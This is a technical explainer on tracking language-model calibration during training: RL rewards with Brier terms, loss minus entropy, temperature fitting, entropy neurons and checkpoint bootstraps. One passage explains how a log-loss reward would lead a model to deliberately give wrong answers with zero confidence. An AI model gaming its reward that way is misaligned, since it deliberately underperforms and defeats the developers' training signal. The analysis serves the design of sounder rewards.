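Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model's answers with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a math problem with the answer key. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model to state its confidence as a number and also tested it on six other datasets.

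| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward plus a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, ECE fell on HotpotQA and rose on the other datasets, but the model's stated confidence rose in both cases. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average stated confidence of about 93% for the base model, assuming it was overconfident throughout, and about 100% after training. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did, so the gap between them shrank. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the gap grew. A developer who tracked ECE only on the training task would have concluded that calibration was improving, even though the model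 was learning to state 100% confidence every time.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On HotpotQA, it fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that, in experiments on two Qwen2.5-Math models, this kind of measure got steadily worse under GRPO as accuracy improved.

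Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured confidence as the probability of the whole response and found something similar. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five sets of math problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

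Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that calibration deteriorated, citing a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in a measure that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, this measure is part of the ECE and can't exceed it, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over only the overconfident predictions, in which case the figure could rise even if fewer predictions were overconfident. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm.

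### Putting a proper score into the reward

The Brier term in the last row of the table makes the reward depend on the stated confidence. If q is that confidence and "correct" is 1 or 0, the reward is

correct − (q − correct)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. In the example with A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16, and answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.20.

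Log loss would not work here, although it is also proper. If a log term replaced the Brier term, an honest answer would get an average reward of p minus the entropy of p, which for A is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores avoid this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight.

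The Brier term cut ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Prompting the ordinary reward-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without such reasoning. But the Brier-trained model's ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high. The reward also calibrates only the number the model writes, so the model's probability of saying A can still go to 1.

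Other results suggest that the Brier reward can lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of about two problems out of 30. Over all five sets of problems, the difference was only 0.9 points when both models output their confidence.

They explain the worse calibration with a proof that, in an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed while confidence changes. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence on its right answers and 80% on its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points above its accuracy. If training makes it right 60% of the time without changing those two confidence levels, its average confidence rises to 86%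 and the gap shrinks to 26 points. The conflict appears only if training also raises the model's confidence in each answer, which GRPO did in their experiment.

The paper's own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that neither reward directly trains the other part of the response. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with how many answers in its group were right, and the penalty is the absolute distance between the stated confidence and that target. The method reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward.

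Like the absolute difference discussed earlier, this is not a proper score. Suppose 60% of a group's answers are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by always giving 80% confidence, which is 20 points too high.

Even a proper reward can teach a model only about the confidence values it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. They prove that the pressure on the probability of stating a given value is proportional to that probability. For example, suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the model states either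 "95%" or "60%". If it states "60%" only 1% of the time, the Brier reward's pressure toward that value is about 25 times weaker than if it stated the two equally often.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had seen AUROC rise from 0.54 to 0.69 with the same reward. They started from a base model and trained on different questions, so the range of confidences each model gave before training may explain why the results differ.

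As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. They then balance the data so that every target value appears equally often, and train the model on the confidence tokens with log loss. Unlike the absolute penalty, log loss is lowest when the model predicts the average target, which before balancing equals the question's success rate. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods they tested, with comparable accuracy.

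## Which other signals reveal a change in calibration?

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the loss barely changes when calibration does, and in reinforcement learning the logged loss may not measure the model's probabilities. Developers can log several other numbers alongside the loss, though each misses some calibration errors. The ones that need the least extra compute use logits the model already produces on held-out text, while others require measuring the curvature of the loss or reading the network's internal layers.

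### Loss minus entropy

The most useful signal is probably the held-out loss minus the average predictive entropy on the same text. A model's predictive entropy is the average loss it would have if the next tokens followed its own probabilities. If the actual loss is higher, the model is overconfident.

The difference is also a slope. Write b for the inverse temperature, 1/T, so that the model applies the softmax to b × z_i. If the next token is y, the loss is

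−b z_y + ln(exp(b z_1) + … + exp(b z_V)),

and its derivative with respect to b is

(p_1 z_1 + … + p_V z_V) − z_y.

Now set b to 1 and subtract the entropy from the loss. Since ln p_i is z_i minus the same constant for every token, the constants cancel:

−ln p_y + (p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_V ln p_V) = (p_1 z_1 + … + p_V z_V) − z_y.

Loss minus entropy, averaged over the text, equals the slope of the average loss with respect to inverse temperature, b, at the model's current temperature. Raising b makes every prediction more confident. A positive slope means the loss would fall if the model were less confident, so the model is overconfident overall. A negative slope indicates underconfidence.

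Checkpoint B from the earlier example states 90% when the true rate is 80%. Its loss is 0.545 nats and its entropy is 0.325 nats, so the slope of the loss with respect to b is the difference, 0.220. As a check, lowering b from 1 to 0.99 reduces the stated probability to 89.8% and the loss by 0.0022 nats, which is 0.01 times the slope.

| Checkpoint | Stated when the true rate is 80% | Loss − entropy (nats) | Confidence − accuracy | Fitted temperature |
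| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 90% | 0.220 | +10 points | 1.58 |
| C | 98% | 0.701 | +18 points | 2.81 |
| Underconfident | 60% | −0.081 | −20 points | 0.29 |

For a yes-or-no question, the loss minus the entropy of the model's prediction equals the calibration gap times the logit of the stated probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). This difference grows in proportion to the gap, whereas the loss added by miscalibration grows with the square of the gap. If a model states 81% when the true rate is 80%, its loss is only 0.0003 nats above the minimum, but its loss minus entropy is 0.0145 nats. About 1,600 questions are enough to reduce the standard error of this difference to 0.0145 nats, compared with the three million needed to detect the change in the loss.

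Errors in opposite directions can cancel when the difference between loss and entropy is averaged. Suppose a model states 90% on half of its questions and is right 80% of the time, and states 80% on the other half and is right 96% of the time. Loss minus entropy is +0.220 nats on the first half and −0.222 on the second, so the average is almost zero, while the ECE is 0.13. Computing the difference separately for each subject or type of text would reveal the errors if the opposite errors fall in different groups.

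The comparison between entropy and loss also depends on which text the developer uses. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that average entropy equals average loss at the end of pretraining for each of four OLMo 2 models and eight Pythia models, measured over about two million tokens per model. For OLMo 2, the text came from the mixture the models had just trained on. We would expect equality there, because multiplying the network's final weight matrix by b multiplies every logit by b, so gradient descent can easily remove any remaining slope of the training loss with respect to b. Equality on held-out text is better evidence, especially when training repeats its examples. The overconfident model with n-gram tables described earlier had a held-out loss 2.33 nats above its entropy.

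Both numbers must come from the same human-written text, unlike in entropy calibration, which uses the entropy of text the model generates.

### The fitted temperature

The loss is a convex function of b, so a positive slope at the current setting means that the loss is lowest at a smaller b, which is a temperature above 1. Loss minus entropy and the fitted temperature always agree on whether a model is overconfident overall, but the temperature also shows how far the model's logits would have to shrink to minimize the loss.

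Guo and colleagues tracked the fitted temperature while training an image classifier on CIFAR-100. It rose throughout training as the network's entropy fell. After temperature scaling, the validation loss and entropy coincided, as the derivation requires. They also proved that temperature scaling gives the highest-entropy predictions for which the average logit of the correct class equals the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. This condition is the same as a slope of zero.

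Fitting a temperature is more demanding for a language model than for an image classifier, because there are far more logits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, storing the logits for 100,000 positions takes 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. It's easier to compute the loss at several temperatures during the evaluation pass and interpolate to find the best one.

A fitted temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the model's confidence. At a temperature of 1.58, a stated 90% is 10 points too high, but a stated 55% is only about 2 points too high and a stated 99.9% about 1 point. Checkpoint A, which gives every answer 50%, has no fitted temperature because its logits are equal, so every temperature gives the same loss. For the same reason, the estimate can be noisy very early in training, when predictions are nearly uniform.

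### Mean confidence minus accuracy

Average confidence minus accuracy can be computed from just the top probability and whether the top prediction was right. Its absolute value is never larger than the ECE on the same predictions, so a large gap is good evidence of miscalibration. Sampling noise doesn't bias it upward, because a perfectly calibrated model's random errors average out instead of adding up. With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

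A small gap between average confidence and accuracy is weak evidence of good calibration because errors can cancel, though they cancel differently than in loss minus entropy. The logistic regression from the earlier counterexample has the best possible slope, so its loss equals its entropy exactly, but its average confidence is 80%, its accuracy is 75% and its ECE is 0.12. Loss minus entropy gives little weight to errors near 50% and a lot to errors in near-certain predictions, while the gap between confidence and accuracy weights them equally. Both measures come from the same evaluation, so it makes sense to log both.

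Confidence and accuracy should also appear as separate curves, since the difference can shrink just because accuracy rises.

The LoRA probe that Nakkiran and colleagues used can reveal a change in calibration for free-form answers grouped by meaning when there is no answer key.

### The generalization gap

Most developers already log training and held-out loss, so they can track the gap between them without extra measurements. A growing gap is a sign of overfitting. In the image experiments described earlier, the difference in error rate between training and held-out data was a rough upper limit on the difference in ECE.

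A model can have no gap between training and held-out loss and still be miscalibrated, as the logistic regression is with unlimited data. In single-pass pretraining the gap stays small, so it gives little information. The gap is also harder to interpret because the logged training loss usually averages over recent steps, during which the weights were changing, while the held-out loss comes from one checkpoint.

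### Why entropy or confidence alone is not enough

A fall in a model's entropy does not show whether its calibration has changed. The careful rain forecaster has a lower entropy than the base-rate forecaster (0.33 nats versus 0.61), and both are perfectly calibrated. The overconfident forecaster has an even lower entropy, 0.06 nats, but is miscalibrated.

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, gives an example from a language model. Steele fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 1,500 of the examples had labels from 100 people each, and the majority label counted as correct. The first three columns of figures come from a single run of each method:

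| Training | Entropy (nats) | Mean confidence | ECE | Validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 0.12 | 96% | 0.018 | 66.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.49 | 80% | 0.149 | 60.7% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.58 | 76% | 0.152 | 54.1% |

Of the three models, the fully fine-tuned one was by far the most confident and also had the lowest ECE. Treating low entropy as a sign of overconfidence would therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order.

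However, the ECE can't come from the validation examples, because a model with 96% confidence and 66.7% accuracy would have an ECE of at least 0.29. The LoRA figures don't fit the validation accuracies either. Steele tracked losses only on training examples, so the ECE probably comes from those too. If the models were about as confident on the validation examples, their ECEs there would be at least 0.29, 0.19 and 0.22, and full fine-tuning might well be the worst calibrated of the three.

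The comparison shows that entropy doesn't measure calibration, but it doesn't show that full fine-tuning calibrates a model better. In Durai's GPT-2 runs, falling entropy went with slightly worse calibration on held-out text. A developer can learn about calibration from entropy by subtracting it from the loss.

### Curvature of the loss

Some researchers have looked for a link between calibration and the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss around the current weights. Sharpness measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in the steepest direction. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked sharpness and ECE while training a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They used five optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, with four learning rates each.

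On training images, ECE and curvature both started low, rose together, peaked at around the same time and then fell. The peak came when the curvature was so high that gradient steps of the chosen size became unstable. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and curvature over the course of training:

| Optimizer | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
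| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

With AdamW and Muon, the correlation disappeared on test images. Under Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. These two optimizers are the most relevant here because AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models and some developers now use Muon.

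Morosini and colleagues explain the link on training data through the margin m, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest other logit. It is negative when the model is wrong. Let Q be the average of e^(−m). On any example, the distance between confidence and correctness (1 or 0) is at most 1 minus the probability of the right class. The softmax makes that at most (K − 1)e^(−m), where K is the number of classes. Averaging gives

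ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q,

and they prove a similar limit for the curvature,

curvature ≤ 2C² × (K − 1) × Q,

where C limits how strongly a change in the weights can move the logits.

Curvature and ECE share an upper limit, but that doesn't force them to move together. The link is tighter once the network classifies every training example correctly. Every bin then has 100% accuracy, so the ECE is the average gap between the network's confidence and 100%, and it is at least Q/K. High curvature then implies a high ECE, provided that C stays bounded. As the margins grow, Q shrinks toward zero and both curvature and ECE must fall, but this also happens when a network memorizes its training set.

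The limits are too loose to explain calibration on new data. Every wrong prediction adds at least 1 to the sum used to compute Q, so with ten classes and a 20% error rate, the limit on ECE is at least 1.8, although ECE can't exceed 1. For a language model that has a 50,000-token vocabulary and predicts half of all next tokens correctly, the limit is at least 25,000. The tighter result doesn't apply to pretraining, because no model predicts every next token correctly.

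Low curvature doesn't seem to improve calibration. SAM, which favors flat regions of the loss, kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its ECE peaked at a similar level. BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, had a lower peak in ECE even though its curvature reached the thousands.

Morosini and colleagues also propose a training objective, CalMO, that adds two penalties to the log loss. One keeps predictions stable under small changes to the image, and the other keeps the margin from changing quickly. They tested it on a larger image network:

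| Optimizer | Training ECE, log loss → CalMO | Test ECE, log loss → CalMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.081 → 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.061 → 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.003 → 0.008 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| SAM | 0.006 → 0.014 | 0.020 → 0.017 |

CalMO had the higher training ECE and the lower test ECE with all four optimizers, though the test difference for SAM is within the variation between runs. Choosing the method with the lower training ECE would have given the higher test ECE each time.

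That warning also applies to language models fine-tuned repeatedly on a small dataset, since they too can memorize their examples. The correlation with curvature may not hold for language models, which Morosini and colleagues leave to future work. Curvature also takes a lot of compute to measure, which is why they used small networks. For a language model, measuring held-out ECE directly would take less compute and be more informative.

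### Confidence in the later layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector's size and multiplies it by a final weight matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. The logit lens applies these last two steps after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there.

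In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) measured accuracy and ECE at every layer on MMLU. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 22 and leveled off by layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell through the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this late drop in ECE a confidence correction phase. Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed similar trends.

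Researchers averaged the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers moved the residual stream. Adding a small step in the average direction lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, but Phi-2's direction didn't work on Mistral or Llama 2.

"Correction" may be too strong a word, because the high ECE at layer 28 isn't an error the model needed to fix. The model never outputs that layer's predictions, and training never scores them. The logit lens also decodes every layer with a matrix trained only for the last one. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses the same method and cautions that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. The upper layers are more informative, and the finding does suggest that late layers could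 change the final calibration without changing the model's choice of answer.

### Neurons that regulate entropy

A few neurons in the last layer act much like a temperature setting. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. The neurons write to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks the components that determine the logits.

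Suppose the vector has a length of 10 and an entropy neuron adds 7.5 at a right angle to it. The new length is 12.5, so normalization shrinks the original part to 80%. All the logits shrink by the same factor, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.25. In the earlier four-token example, the probability of "all" would fall from 0.44 to 0.41, and the ranking would stay the same. The model can adjust this effect at every token, whereas temperature scaling uses one value throughout.

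Stolfo and colleagues tested entropy neurons by capping their activity at its average level. One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raised the loss when the model was right, but prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong. On text that repeated itself, where the model is usually very confident, suppressing that neuron cut entropy by up to 70%. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models.

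These neurons can change confidence with little effect on the loss. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), disabling three of them in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. If loss and entropy both started at 3 nats, the gap between them would change by about 0.09 nats, while the loss would change by 0.003 nats.

Entropy neurons have two drawbacks as a signal to log. First, they are hard to identify consistently across models. They have large output weights in GPT-2, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) finds that in Llama-3-8B their weights are smaller than those of other neurons. Second, their weights may stay the same when confidence changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds nearly identical entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so changes in these neurons' weights can't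 explain the change in confidence. Their activity could still differ, since it depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

Little work has examined how such components develop during training. A post on the forum LessWrong, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*, follows one dimension of the residual stream and three final-layer neurons over 600 training steps, as the loss falls from 10.8 to 3.6 nats. That covers only the beginning of a typical run. Joshi and colleagues do not establish how the correction in later layers arises during pretraining, so it isn't clear whether a change inside the network would appear before or after a change in held-out calibration, or not at all.

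## How can calibration be tracked from checkpoint to checkpoint?

The most dependable way to track calibration during training is to give every checkpoint the same held-out test. This takes little compute compared with training. Based on the figures Wang and colleagues list for the smaller Olmo 3 model, each training step covered about 4.2 million tokens. A test of 5,000 questions with 200 tokens each has one million tokens and requires no gradients.

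### What to run at every checkpoint

1. **Fix the test before training starts.** Choose the held-out questions, the prompt, the answer format and the groups to report separately, such as subjects or languages. A change to any of these partway through can look like a change in the model.
2. **Save the logits.** For each question, store the logits of the answer options, the correct option and the group. For 5,000 questions with four options, the logits take up 80 kilobytes.
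3. **Fit one temperature on half of the questions and score the other half.** Then swap the halves, so that every question gets a score from a temperature fitted without it. Use the same halves at every checkpoint.
4. **Log the results.** Record the log loss before and after scaling, the difference between them, the fitted temperature, accuracy, average confidence, and ECE or SmoothECE with an interval.
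5. **Repeat the measurements for each group.**

The loss after temperature scaling estimates refinement error, and the loss before scaling minus the loss after it estimates calibration error. A slightly negative difference means that there was no meaningful miscalibration for temperature scaling to correct. For free-form answers, an evaluator can save the most common sampled answer to each question and use its share of the samples as the confidence. Instead of fitting a temperature, the evaluator then fits an increasing curve from confidence to accuracy.

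Berta and colleagues fit the temperature by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the temperature where the slope of the log loss is zero. Thirty halvings are enough. If a checkpoint gets every validation question right, the best temperature is zero, which would make every prediction certain. To prevent this, they mix a little of the uniform distribution into the scaled predictions.

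They also found that fitting and scoring on the same questions worked as well as splitting the questions between the two steps. This is plausible because fitting a single number on the scored questions understates the loss by only about 1/n nats per question, where n is the number of questions. The error is 0.0002 nats with 5,000 questions but 0.01 with 100, so splitting matters mainly for small groups.

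Rounded probabilities are a poor substitute for logits. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) recalibrated Laya, a classifier that reads a text and gives a probability to each option on a list. They used its probabilities rounded to four decimals. For questions with 12 options, many probabilities rounded to zero, and the fitted temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on which small number replaced the zeros.

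ECE must be computed separately for each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints whose confidence is always 60% but whose accuracies are 50% and 70%. Each has an ECE of 0.10, but pooling their answers gives an ECE of zero because their combined accuracy is 60%.

### Reading the log

Imagine a fine-tuning run tested on 5,000 yes-or-no questions:

| Step | Accuracy | Average confidence | Log loss | Log loss after scaling | Difference | Temperature | ECE |
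| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 75% | 76.4% | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.014 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 85.7% | 0.458 | 0.434 | 0.024 | 1.5 | 0.057 |
| 3,000 | 82% | 91.5% | 0.489 | 0.409 | 0.080 | 2.0 | 0.095 |

Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the loss fell by 0.042 nats while ECE quadrupled. Refinement error fell by 0.065 nats, but growing overconfidence added 0.023 nats to the loss.

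Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the unscaled loss rose by about 0.03 nats while the loss after scaling kept falling. The model was still getting better at telling the two answers apart, and overconfidence accounts for the whole rise. A developer watching only the unscaled loss would probably stop training.

Step 2,000 has the lowest loss, but step 1,000 is better calibrated and step 3,000 has less refinement error. A developer who plans to recalibrate should take step 3,000 and divide its logits by 2. One who has to use the probabilities as they are would do better with step 2,000, since its raw loss is lowest. (I built this example so that a temperature removes all the calibration error. Real checkpoints would keep some.)

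### Is the difference between two checkpoints real?

The loss after scaling fell by 0.025 nats between steps 2,000 and 3,000. A paired bootstrap estimates how much that figure depends on which questions happened to be in the test:

1. Draw 5,000 questions at random from the 5,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the measure for both checkpoints on this same draw, and subtract.
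3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

Using the same draw of questions for both checkpoints is important because neighboring checkpoints mostly get the same questions right, so much of the sampling error cancels in the subtraction. In Wang and colleagues' counts, between 90% and 100% of pretraining, the smaller Olmo 3 model went from wrong to right on 289 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions and from right to wrong on 249. Its accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of that rise is 0.47 points if we pair the questions and 0.96 if we treat the two results as independent. Pairing reduced the standard error about as much as having four times as many questions would.

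If pairing also halves the standard error in the imaginary run, the interval for the 0.025-nat fall is about 0.014 to 0.036, which excludes zero. Without pairing, it would be about 0.004 to 0.047.

When several questions share a passage, the bootstrap should resample whole passages, and for running text, whole documents. A developer who compares many pairs of checkpoints should expect some false alarms. On average, one in 20 comparisons with no real difference will have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

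Bootstrap intervals for ECE are biased upward because each draw repeats some questions and omits others, which adds noise, and noise raises ECE. Khan and Misri report an ECE of 0.073 after recalibration with an interval of 0.068 to 0.127, so the estimate is near the bottom of the interval. Most of this bias cancels when we subtract one checkpoint's ECE from another's, if the two have similar accuracy and confidence. The difference in log loss before and after scaling largely avoids the problem because calculating it doesn't involve absolute values.

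### Variation between training runs

A paired bootstrap can show that one checkpoint is better calibrated than another on questions of this kind, but not whether the result would hold if the model were retrained with the same recipe and a different random seed. Changing the seed changes the order of the data and any randomly initialized weights.

Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya four times with different seeds, computing ECE separately for four groups of questions and averaging the results. The four runs had ECEs of 0.059, 0.051, 0.064 and 0.055, a standard deviation of about 0.005. At that standard deviation, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.014 about one time in 20. But with only four runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.02. After recalibration the average was lower but the spread was wider, with ECEs of 0.029, 0.026, 0.054 and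 0.030. Laya is a small classifier and its test questions were synthetic, so a developer would need to measure the spread again for a language model, perhaps with several short runs of a smaller one.

Some changes are far too large for seeds to explain. In a companion report, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), they fine-tuned Laya on small subsets of the training data, first for the usual 4 epochs and then for many more:

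| Training examples | Epochs | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 143 | 4 → 54 | 74.3% → 76.2% | 6.7% → 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 → 20 | 78.7% → 80.6% | 5.3% → 13.1% |

Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant in a paired test. With 564 examples, a second 4-epoch run with a different seed reached 80.9%, slightly higher than the long run. The long runs had only one seed each, but their ECE rose by 8 and 14 percentage points, many times the spread between the four full-data runs. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked a much less calibrated model that may not have been more accurate.

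### Choosing by the loss after scaling

Berta and colleagues proposed choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, using images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs each time, and kept 10% of the training images for validation.

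In every run, they picked the best epoch by several criteria. They then applied temperature scaling to all the chosen models, so any differences come from the choice of epoch. These are the average log losses on test images:

| Network and dataset | Chosen by log loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log loss after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
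| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Choosing a checkpoint by the loss after scaling was never worse than choosing by the raw loss. It lowered the test loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by almost nothing on SVHN. The gain on CIFAR-100 came from more informative probabilities rather than higher accuracy, since ResNet-18's accuracy was 73.0% when chosen by the loss after scaling and 73.2% when chosen by the raw loss.

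The method also lowered the loss on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and Berta and colleagues warn that even a single temperature can overfit a small validation set.

In the imaginary run, calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error, but the order can be reversed. In Berta and colleagues' theoretical analysis of logistic regression, calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, which resembles what they saw with images. Refinement error reaches its minimum first when a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones. In that case, choosing a checkpoint by the loss after scaling means stopping earlier than choosing by the unscaled loss. The log works for both cases because it shows the two errors separately.

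None of these experiments involved language models. The closest evidence comes from *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which found that a checkpoint that looks worse than another can become the better one after both get the same treatment at the end of training. The treatments were temperature scaling, ensembling (averaging the predictions of several models) and stochastic weight averaging (averaging the weights of several checkpoints). The paper recommends applying the treatment before choosing a checkpoint. According to Berta and colleagues, this brought large gains in the instruction tuning of language models as well as in image classification.

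Temperature scaling alone can never reverse a ranking by accuracy, but the two kinds of averaging can.

### When a temperature is not enough

Durai gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending against releasing the GPT-2 checkpoints from steps 1,550 to 2,900, when calibration had worsened. Calibration didn't recover in the last 100 steps either, so avoiding poor calibration altogether would mean giving up the second half of training. Durai also recommends temperature scaling at deployment, and where scaling works, there is little reason to avoid late checkpoints.

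Temperature scaling is less likely to work on text unlike the validation set, such as Durai's news articles. ECE on Wikipedia text was so low that a temperature fitted there would probably be close to 1 and would leave most of the larger ECE on news text. Fitting the temperature on labeled news text might fix this. Without such text, an earlier checkpoint could be the safer choice if it answers well enough.

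Khan and Misri measured how well recalibration carries over to new data. They fitted a temperature for each group of Laya's questions on six test sets and applied it to the seventh, rotating through all seven. The group-averaged ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, though ECE rose on two of the seven sets. When they split the questions at random instead, the group-averaged ECE was 0.073. They repeated both tests on 33 versions of the model, and recalibration helped 31 with random splits but only 21 when the test set was new.

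Laya was also overconfident on some groups of questions and underconfident on others, which a single temperature can't correct. On questions with 12 options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. These errors partly canceled in the pooled ECE, which was 0.073.

Using one temperature for all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. It softened every prediction, which the 12-option questions needed, but made the model even more underconfident on the larger group of questions with three to five options. The log loss for whether the top answer was right still fell from 0.694 to 0.660, so a developer who logged only the loss would have counted the change as an improvement. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the pooled ECE to 0.039.

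Calibration estimates from small groups of questions are noisy, so using more groups isn't always better. Laya had an ECE of 0.154 on 25 yes-or-no questions, but a perfectly calibrated model would score above 0.195 on them one time in 20, so Laya's error could be due to chance. Larger groups can hide errors in opposite directions. Among the questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese text and overconfident by 15 on Arabic.

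### Estimators that outlive their checkpoint

Some developers train a separate estimator to predict whether the model's answer is right. If they keep using the same estimator as the model trains further, its predictions may reflect which questions an earlier checkpoint could answer correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the Olmo 3 and Marin checkpoints described earlier. For Olmo, they trained LoRA adapters on checkpoints from the first 30% of pretraining to rate confidence in an answer on a scale from 0 to 9. They then attached the adapters to checkpoints from 40% onward. For comparison, they trained other adapters directly on those later checkpoints.

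The hardest part of the test was the contrast set, which contained the questions that only one of two checkpoints got right. Recognizing obscure questions doesn't help on this set, because both checkpoints are asked the same questions.

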